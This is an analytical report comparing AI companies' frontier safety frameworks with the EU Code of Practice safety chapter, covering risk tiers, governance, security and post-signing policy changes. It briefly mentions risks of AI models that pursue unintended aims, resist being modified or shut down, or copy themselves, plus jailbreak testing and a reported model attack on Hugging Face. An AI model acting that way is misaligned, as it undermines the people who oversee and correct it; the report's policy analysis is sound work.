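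In the same month, CSET reached an apparently opposite conclusion, writing that the chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Its first reason was that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, which left each free to decide when a release was due. Its second was that in one review, fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and the existing tests seemed to lack validity.

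The European Commission describes the chapter as an outline of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", which suggests that it records what the best companies do. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs, who were assessing their own work, called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards.

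CSET's findings and those of the mapping study can both be right, because the study checked whether companies had written anything on a subject, while CSET assessed whether their work on it was thorough.

### How far the companies' frameworks went

The SaferAI ratings provide the most detail. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the company did not mention the matter) to 100% (it met the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than those qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate".

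Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Best practices combined |
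|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The difference between the middle and right-hand columns explains much of the disagreement. Researchers will often find a precedent if they look across the whole industry, but will find large gaps if they look at any single company. Even a code that only gathered the best existing practices would have required every company to do much more than it had promised.

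These scores don't measure compliance with the Code. The researchers noted that their criteria resemble some of its provisions, but they deliberately set an ambitious standard. Some of the frameworks, including xAI's final version of August 2025, also came out after the Code, so the ratings don't reliably show what companies were doing before it. A high score might reflect the Code's influence, but if a practice was still missing from every framework after July 2025, it probably wasn't common before.

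The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a more direct comparison in November 2025. It placed summaries of eight companies' frameworks next to the chapter's measures, without grading them. One part, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), covers safety and security mitigations, and others cover risk identification and governance. The institute found no public safety framework for three of the eight companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

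Both comparisons used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026, so Anthropic's scores reflect the company around the time of the Code, not today.

### Three measures compared

The mapping study's conclusion has the strongest support on security (Measure 6.2). Amazon's framework, with nearly three pages on security, already specified the 256-bit encryption that the chapter calls for. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for its containment measures, Microsoft 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each. Measure 7.3 mentions a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, and at least one company, Google DeepMind, used RAND's security levels in its framework. Developers could therefore arrive at similar security rules without having read the Code.

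Even on security, CSET's point was valid for the weaker companies. Meta scored 10%, and xAI and Naver scored 0%. xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

**Risk tiers (Measure 4.1).** The idea of tiers clearly came from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had graded thresholds for different responses, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical". The chapter went further by requiring measurable tiers. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was more measurable. It would be reached if progress equal to the step from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and if that pace lasted for several months.

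On risk thresholds, the companies were closer to the Code than CSET suggests when it says that thresholds were almost universally undefined. CSET is right in the narrow sense that no company stated both how much harm it would accept and how likely that harm could be. But eight of the 12 had at least partly described in words the outcomes they wanted to avoid. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The chapter doesn't require companies to state a probability, since they can define their tiers by capability alone.

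The companies' frameworks were further from the chapter in which risks they covered. Every signatory needs tiers for all four specified risks, and several companies had deliberately left some out. Cohere rejected radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it thought the research was too immature. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had consulted experts on highly persuasive AI and decided that the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. Google DeepMind had thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) but called them exploratory and refused to attach acceptance criteria to them.

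**Responsibility for risk (Measure 8.1).** Here CSET was largely right. Each of the chapter's four responsibilities had a forerunner, but usually at a different company:

- For oversight, a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions, and Naver's board or its risk management committee makes the final ones.
- For ownership, Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives.
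- For support and monitoring, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. SaferAI could not tell whether this person's job is to make decisions or to check them, which is the separation that the chapter asks for.
- For assurance, Microsoft refers to independent internal audit, though it isn't clear that the auditors examine AI risks themselves. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit.

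No company scored well on all four. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. In its comparison, the Future of Life Institute similarly found no mention of internal or external audit in Meta's or xAI's framework, and no body at xAI that oversees these risks.

However, the drafters could borrow this arrangement from other industries. Banks have long separated the people who take risks from the chief risk officers and internal auditors who check those risks. SaferAI suggested that AI companies could improve their governance more easily than their risk analysis because other industries offer established models.

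### What ratings of documents leave out

SaferAI scored what companies promised in their frameworks, and companies can do more or less than they promise. A company's lawyers might keep a good practice out of a public document because a detailed promise creates liability. As early as 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list. Stelling and colleagues gave the company no credit for this under its current framework because they could not tell whether the practice had continued.

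OpenAI's framework also left it to the company to decide when outside testing was warranted. According to the Future of Life Institute, which relied on OpenAI's own account, when OpenAI released GPT-5 it had both internal and external assessments, treated the model as having reached its High threshold, and had third parties test the safeguards. A reader could not have known from the framework alone that OpenAI would do this.

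Companies also break their commitments. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber capability thresholds in the draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published that August, no longer contained specific capability thresholds, so someone who read only that version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded any.

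A company that sets a precise threshold scores well with SaferAI even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The choice of evidence can also change how the companies rank. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Unlike SaferAI, AI Lab Watch took account of safety research and other conduct.

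A company that adds a rule on external testing to its framework after signing the Code may have changed what it does or written down what it was already doing, so the new rule alone doesn't show that the Code changed the company.

### The distinctive measures

A measure that appears elsewhere is useful evidence of borrowing from the chapter if few or no companies had it in their frameworks, the Seoul commitments did not already include it, and its details are specific enough to recognise. Four parts of the chapter meet these conditions, some more clearly than others.

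1. **Forecasts of the next risk tier (Measure 1.1).** The Seoul commitments asked companies to monitor how close a model was to a threshold, which requires a measurement but no date. SaferAI's account of the frameworks mentions no forecasts of this kind. The nearest thing is xAI's plan to survey its employees about important future developments in AI, which is in the version of August 2025. A dated forecast, tied to a company's own tiers, would be a strong sign that its author had read the Code.

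2. **The four responsibilities as a set (Measure 8.1).** A risk officer or an audit proves little, for the reasons above. A document that divided responsibility for AI risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance would be much more telling, particularly if it kept those names.

3. **Unredacted access for a regulator (Measures 1.4 and 7.7).** Companies had promised governments less than this, and usually only when something had gone wrong or was about to. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a critical threshold and posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, as the Future of Life Institute noted. Under the chapter,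 the AI Office receives the whole framework and every model report as a matter of routine. Regulators in many fields demand confidential documents, though, so a foreign law with the same general duty might owe nothing to Brussels. The chapter's details would be better evidence: five business days for the framework, and redactions in model reports only where national security law requires them.

4. **A limit on holding back evaluators' findings (Measure 3.5).** All 12 companies scored 0% on SaferAI's criterion for letting outside evaluators report without interference, which is as clear a gap as the ratings contain. Some may have made such promises in contracts or in the terms of programmes that pay people to find flaws, which SaferAI did not score. The idea also has a precedent in computer security, where researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The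 chapter's limit of 30 business days and its application to tests of a model's dangerous capabilities are what would identify the Code as the source.

The duty to describe how outside actors influence release decisions does not qualify, because paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments had already asked companies to explain how governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks. The chapter narrows this to the decision to proceed with a model. A later text that used the narrower form might have followed the Code, but one that only described the company's outside advisers could equally have followed Seoul.

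If a company's new framework lists all four of the chapter's specified risks, that supports other evidence of borrowing from the chapter but is not enough on its own. SaferAI found that nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four risk areas, and that only Google DeepMind covered all four that SaferAI looked for. But the individual risks were familiar to the whole industry, and a company that already tracked three of them could have added the fourth after its own research.

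## The American companies that signed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and all three had safety frameworks before it existed. If the chapter's distinctive measures have spread into company policy, they are most likely to appear in the documents these companies have published since July 2025.

### The signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best-known American companies on the list are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. ServiceNow and WRITER, which sell AI software to businesses, are also American. Most of the others are European, such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The Commission mentions xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the major Chinese developers are not on the list.

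The number has fallen since the Code opened for signature. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), citing the Commission, reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. That is four or five more than in September 2026, depending on whether the 26 included xAI. The Commission doesn't explain the drop on its page. It notes that new signatures may take time to appear, but such a delay wouldn't reduce the number, so some companies have probably withdrawn, merged or closed. None of the large American developers has left. Euronews named Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI in August 2025, and Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) also named Anthropic. All six are still on the list.

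The safety chapter applies only to companies that have a model with systemic risk, and the Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which companies do. OpenAI has stated in writing that its Irish subsidiary provides such models in the EU. Anthropic has published a document to meet the duties that come with them. The evidence for Google is less direct. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama as examples of what the chapter covers.

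Amazon and Microsoft have safety frameworks for advanced models, which suggests that they expected to build such models but doesn't show that they have crossed the threshold. IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER are not among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. Their signatures are weak evidence that anyone has adopted the chapter's methods.

### What the companies said when they signed

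OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, that it would sign. In an update to its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), it said that it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance and that its own work had helped to inform a code "based on industry best practices". A longer announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made the signature conditional on approval by the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. Most of the announcement is about business. OpenAI described the member states as among its top markets and launched a campaign for European data centres, AI in schools and funds for start-ups. Its main request was that the rules be simple for smaller European companies to follow.

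Anthropic said that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon Anthropic’s own Responsible Scaling Policy". It had a reservation about flexibility, arguing that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers and that different risks need different methods. It wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to set common standards for evaluation.

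Google was the least enthusiastic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final text was better than the first drafts but said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. It gave three examples: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright concern has nothing to do with safety. The concern about approvals is puzzling as a complaint about the safety chapter, which has no approval step. The concern about trade secrets could well refer to the model reports, which the AI Office receives almost unredacted.

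Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July that his company would probably sign, as China Daily (2025) reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the Code as recognition of what they already did. They had an interest in saying so, because companies prefer to be seen as having shaped a rule rather than merely having to follow it. But the earlier frameworks largely support their claim on thresholds and safeguards. None of the three announcements mentions a safety practice that the company would have to start or change.

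Companies also had a self-interested reason to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and a company could want that protection without considering the chapter a good guide to safety. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### OpenAI's second framework

After signing the Code, OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised in April 2025, and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. The new document is both the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI wrote under the Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that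 the new document applies parts of it to particular legal duties.

The document draws on the Code, California's act and OpenAI's own policy, so a reader can make a reasonable guess at where each part came from.

| Part of the 2026 framework | Likeliest source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation as one of four risks | The Code | The chapter lists it; California's act does not |
| Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | California | The chapter gives no such figures |
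| Cyber, biological and chemical tiers | OpenAI | They closely follow thresholds in the Preparedness Framework |
| A decision every six months on whether to update model reports | The Code | OpenAI cites the Code's own exemption |
| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | The Code | OpenAI says this is "for EU purposes" |
| Publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | California | The Code requires a changelog for the AI Office, not the public |

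The first row is the best evidence of influence. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before the Code appeared. Yet a year later it had a public document that listed manipulation and defined it in terms close to the chapter's. Neither California's act nor OpenAI's own policy can explain that change.

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It defines none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release deals with many of the risks better than testing it beforehand. Measure 4.1 nevertheless requires measurable tiers for all four categories. The longer version that goes to the AI Office may include tiers for manipulation.

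Nuclear and radiological risks have a similar gap. OpenAI includes them in the category's name, but the upper two tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says this is because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

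OpenAI uses the lower figures, such as 50 deaths, for legal purposes. For its own policy, it has kept the older definition of severe harm from its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the threshold at thousands of casualties. The difference between the two definitions therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI became far stricter after signing the Code.

### The distinctive measures in OpenAI's documents

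The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not forecast when OpenAI will reach its next tier. If a later version did, the Code's influence would not be the only possible explanation. In an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team was already "forecasting" dangerous capabilities. Forecasting privately is much less than publishing a date, but it shows that the company was already familiar with the idea.

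OpenAI names only one of the chapter's four responsibilities, oversight, and gives it to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. It doesn't say who owns the risk, who monitors it or who provides assurance, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

OpenAI says that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the chapter requires external evaluation with only two exceptions. OpenAI doesn't promise to let evaluators publish what they find. It does explain that outsiders might affect a release by advising its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses proposed deployments. It also lists the US government and the European Commission among those whose feedback it uses "where appropriate". This sort of explanation was already part of the Seoul commitments, so it isn't a sign that OpenAI borrowed from the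 Code.

OpenAI says that it records the conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold, allows for safety margins when it judges a risk, and runs lighter tests at trigger points between full assessments. All three are among the chapter's less conspicuous procedures. The safety margins might have come from OpenAI's own experience, since it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

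OpenAI uses one public document for both California and the EU, so American and European readers see the same risks and tiers. But it applies its rules on updating model reports only to models subject to the AI Act, and it divides responsibility between OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. This is compliance with EU law, and it is a Brussels effect only if work for the AI Office has led OpenAI to change a model that Americans also use.

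The document also leaves out model development, which Measure 4.2 of the chapter covers. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally. OpenAI did have a rule for development before the Code was final. In February 2025 it said that a model could continue in development only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

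On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to impose fines, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which describes how its practices match the Code. The company says it has "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU's rules. Most of the evidence it gives is older than the Code. It cites testing before release, system cards (reports that accompany a new model), a network of external testers, and the Preparedness Framework, and describes several of these as things it has done "for years".

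The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the only safety item that is both new and connected to the Code. OpenAI doesn't go through the ten commitments, report any test result or identify a release it delayed or restricted because of the chapter. It also doesn't mention its models' attack on Hugging Face earlier that month.

The account gives more space to cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its strongest cyber models, and says that since May 2026 it has worked with EU and national agencies to equip them. The chapter lists staged access for vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, so the programme could count as following the chapter. But OpenAI connects the work to a separate Commission plan on cybersecurity, and it also has commercial reasons to supply European governments with models it sells.

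OpenAI does attribute one change to an EU code, the one on labelling AI-generated content. It says that it is extending its methods for marking such content to more types of output, including text, "consistent with our commitments" under that code. It makes no comparable statement about the safety chapter. Since the company was willing to give European rules some credit, this omission is more significant than it would be in a document written for an American audience.

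OpenAI gives American readers a different account. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, proposes a federal framework based on the "emerging consensus reflected in state frontier safety laws". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, identifies those laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Both accounts suit their audiences, and neither is good evidence of where OpenAI's practices came from.

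### Google DeepMind's revision

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, about two months after the Code came out. The new version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded its coverage of models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Code's safety chapter lists both risks.

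Google had just promised to sign the Code when it added the new threshold, so the Code may have prompted the change. But the company had already been doing research on manipulation, and a developer could add one more risk on its own initiative. Unlike OpenAI, Google put the new threshold in its main framework rather than in a separate compliance document. If the Code did prompt the change, this is the closest any of the three companies has come to applying part of the chapter worldwide.

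### Anthropic's policy after signing

Anthropic has always wanted others to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy. On the page that lists the policy's versions, it writes that risk governance should be "exportable". It is less clear that the Code has influenced Anthropic's policy.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists no versions between 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, and 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic therefore did not change its main safety policy until more than six months after it had signed the Code and the duties in the AI Act had begun to apply to it.

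When the policy did change, it moved further from the chapter in some ways. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the new version had dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, which the old version had listed as under assessment rather than as a formal category. The chapter requires signatories to have tiers for all of these. A company that used the chapter as the model for its worldwide policy would hardly have removed them seven months after agreeing to sign.

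Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) describes as part of how it meets the requirements of the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The policy itself remains a "voluntary framework", in Anthropic's words, and the company had revised it four more times by July 2026.

California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to put what the law demands in one document and their wider aims in another. Under the law, as Stelling and colleagues note, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Every ambitious promise in a framework with legal force is therefore a possible liability, and moving such promises to a separate document can reduce the risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this as its reason. OpenAI says, correctly, that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in places and uses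 different definitions.

### The pledge to pause

The most important change in version 3.0 is that it no longer contains Anthropic's original promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. That promise implied that Anthropic would pause if it had to.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which Anthropic used to expect of itself at higher levels of capability. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

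Anthropic gives three reasons. The first is that tests have not shown clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. The second is that American politics has turned against regulation, and the third is that one company can't meet the most demanding standards alone. Williams and Freund add, from their reading of the policy, that the old thresholds also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it had reached them.

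The first and last of these are lessons from using the policy. The others are mainly about competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund think this problem is real, though the argument is convenient for Anthropic. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and although they first reacted negatively, they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their main worry is that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without offering anything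 in return.

In return, Anthropic offers more disclosure. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment, and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports explain why the company went ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider them broadly consistent with the reports that the Code and SB 53 require, so either could have influenced them. Anthropic traces them to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, which came after all three drafts of the Code but before the final version, so the timing doesn't show whether the Code influenced them. Either way, publishing the reports goes beyond the Code, which asks companies to publish only summaries.

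None of this indicates that the Code constrained Anthropic's decision on pausing. Anthropic mentions the Code once in its explanation, as an example of governments taking up the principles behind its policy. It presents the Code and the American state laws together as requirements to write and publish frameworks. But Measure 4.2 also requires every signatory, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, to hold back a model whose risks it has not found acceptable. If Anthropic believed this rule would stop those companies, its argument about reckless competitors would be much weaker, at least for models sold in Europe. Anthropic doesn't discuss this point, which makes sense if it expects each company to set its own tiers generously enough never to be stopped. The chapter makes that possible.

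The Code may still limit what Anthropic can do under its new policy. Anthropic was still a signatory in September 2026, and dropping a voluntary pledge did not release it from Measure 4.2. The new policy allows Anthropic to release a model even if it concludes in a Risk Report that the overall danger from AI is unacceptably high, on the grounds that the model adds little to a danger competitors have already created. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. But the chapter covers the risks from the signatory's own model, so Anthropic would have to persuade the AI Office that those risks were acceptable on their own. The Office could not penalise Anthropic for getting that judgement wrong until more than five months after the policy changed in February 2026.

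## Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is a useful comparison for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed. If Meta's safety policy has changed in the same ways as theirs, signing the Code explains less of the change.

The AI Act applies to Meta as much as to the signatories, so comparing them can help to show the effect of signing, but not the effect of EU law. Showing the law's effect would require a comparison with a developer that doesn't sell in Europe.

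### What Meta objected to

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, eight days after it came out. As Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with European companies that had criticised the rules, and predicted that over-reach would hold back advanced models in Europe.

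Kaplan named no chapter or measure in these remarks, so which ones he meant has to be inferred. His complaint about scope fits the safety chapter in several places. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside testers, whereas the chapter requires external evaluators before release and free access for independent researchers afterwards. The chapter also covers how a company should divide responsibility among its executives and promote a healthy risk culture, which Article 55 doesn't mention. The drafters could reply that the article requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that independent testing is part of the state of the art. That argument is plausible for outside testers but harder to defend for staff surveys on risk culture.

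The same complaint applies to the copyright chapter, which Google and xAI both criticised. It applies least to the transparency chapter, because that chapter mainly gives companies a form for documentation that Article 53 already requires.

The safety chapter creates legal uncertainty. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones and keep up with a changing "state of the art". The chapter was also awkward for Meta, which had said it intended to keep releasing models openly (Meta, 2025), because signatories need safeguards that hold up on downloaded copies and the chapter doesn't specify what would be enough.

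Meta still faces this uncertainty without signing, because Articles 53 and 55 bind it either way and are much vaguer than the Code. The complaint makes more sense if Meta was worried about being held to the Code's details, since the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow them.

### The replies from the Commission and the drafters

In response, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bloomberg that companies that didn't sign would have to demonstrate "other means of compliance" and might face more scrutiny, according to Tech Edition (2025). MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) added that the Commission regarded the Code as the benchmark for showing compliance. In these remarks, the Commission didn't answer the charge that the Code goes beyond the Act, but it addressed the charge indirectly two weeks later, when it found the Code adequate.

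The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in a general statement, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk obligations. They assumed this because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, and they said they had repeatedly told the AI Office about the assumption. They also asked the Office to keep providing guidance on how to comply.

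Both points partly support Kaplan. Rules written for 15 companies could be a poor fit for the many more that the 10^25 threshold may bring in, and a text that needs continuing guidance leaves some questions open. But neither point helps Meta's case much, because the chairs had in mind providers like Meta, which are large and work on the most advanced models.

### What refusal changed for Meta

Meta's duties under the Act stayed the same after it rejected the Code, but it must find its own way to show that it meets them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which Meta would compare its practices with the Code.

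It is unclear how Meta has made its case to the AI Office. It could point to its public revised safety framework from April 2026 and its public reports on the models it has released since. In the framework, Meta promises to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as appropriate, but it doesn't name those authorities.

### Meta's framework before and after the Code

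Meta wrote its first framework to fulfil the Seoul commitments. Version 1.1, which AGORA dates to 3 February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta sorted models into three risk levels: moderate ("release"), high ("do not release") and critical ("stop development"). An unnamed leadership team approved each release.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document on 7 April 2026. The changelog lists no version between the two documents, so Meta recorded no changes for almost nine months after the Code's publication. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

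The description is partly right about thresholds. Under the old framework, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning the attack depended on it. Under the new one, a model can reach the high or critical level if it could "substantially contribute", a lower bar. But Meta also replaced the instruction to stop development with "Develop with Mitigations".

That change is smaller than it looks, because the old framework already allowed work to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards, and the new one allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta more clearly loosened its rules on who can use a critical model. It used to restrict access to a small number of experts, and now promises "heightened access controls". Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. Anthropic had signed the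 Code and Meta had refused, so signing doesn't explain why either company softened its language.

Meta's thresholds also became easier to measure. In 2025 it had argued that the science of evaluation couldn't yet provide definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker. The new framework contains several figures:

- **Cyber offence.** Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If it solves at least 75% of those in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and tests it on harder tasks, such as breaking into a realistic company network.
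- **Biological weapons.** As an example of its criteria for release, Meta requires a model to refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the questions in one benchmark, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round the safeguards.
- **Loss of control.** Meta runs more demanding tests once a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

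A measurable threshold can still be lenient. A model could meet the biological threshold while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions when under attack. Still, Meta moved towards the measurable tiers that Measure 4.1 calls for, although it had not signed the Code.

### The distinctive measures in Meta's framework

The new framework contains none of the four distinctive measures in full. Meta describes the capabilities it expects from each model and compares them with those of similar models, as it did in 2025, but it gives no date by which it expects to reach a higher threshold. Meta doesn't offer a regulator unredacted reports. It will state in its reports how much access external evaluators had, but it involves outside experts only "where appropriate" and doesn't promise to let them publish their findings.

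Meta comes closest to the Code on responsibility for risk. It describes a "Lines of Defense" model, a standard arrangement in banking. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and writes the reports. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. An internal governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management, and the board oversees compliance.

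These roles roughly match the chapter's ownership, monitoring and oversight responsibilities, but none covers internal audit, the core of the fourth. The roles are also less separate than in the chapter, because the director answers to an executive who can approve a release. Meta could have taken the whole arrangement from banks rather than from the chapter.

Meta will review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework's "adequacy" or its own "adherence" to it has been undermined. The review must consider how Meta expects to develop and deploy models over the next 12 months, and the two officials must then confirm the new version. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, requires a review with the same triggers, the same two questions and the same 12-month horizon, and it also uses "confirm" to mean approving a framework. Any one of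 these similarities could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that someone at Meta consulted the Code while writing the passage.

Meta doesn't credit the Code but probably borrowed from it. One would expect this from a company that had refused to sign the Code but still had to compare itself with it to show that it complied with the Act.

Other changes have more than one possible source. Meta now treats a model as "Frontier AI" if its training used at least 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU threshold but the same as California's in SB 53. A model trained with less computation can also qualify because of its capabilities. Meta's promise to publicly explain changes to the framework also fits California's law better than the Code. The new section on loss of control could have come from the chapter, from rival companies or from Meta's own work on more autonomous models.

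### Meta's reports on its models

Meta also promised to publish a report on each advanced model it releases, whether or not the public can download it. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, found the remaining risks of using the model in the Meta AI assistant acceptable. Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated an updated model as high risk before safeguards. Meta released it on the grounds that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every domain.

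Meta may remove trade secrets from these reports, but it has promised the public more than the summaries that the Code requires in some cases. It has promised the AI Office less in writing than a signatory must provide.

Meta therefore made several of the changes that signatories made, including new coverage of loss of control and more detailed reporting, so signing the Code evidently wasn't necessary for making them. This doesn't mean that the Code had no effect, because it seems to have had some influence on Meta's review process.

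### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported the company's explanation for Reuters. xAI said that it supported AI safety and that the AI Act and the Code had "a portion that promotes AI safety". Other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were over-reach.

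xAI didn't identify the requirements it considered detrimental. The European Commission's response was the same as for Meta, but limited to two subjects: xAI has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

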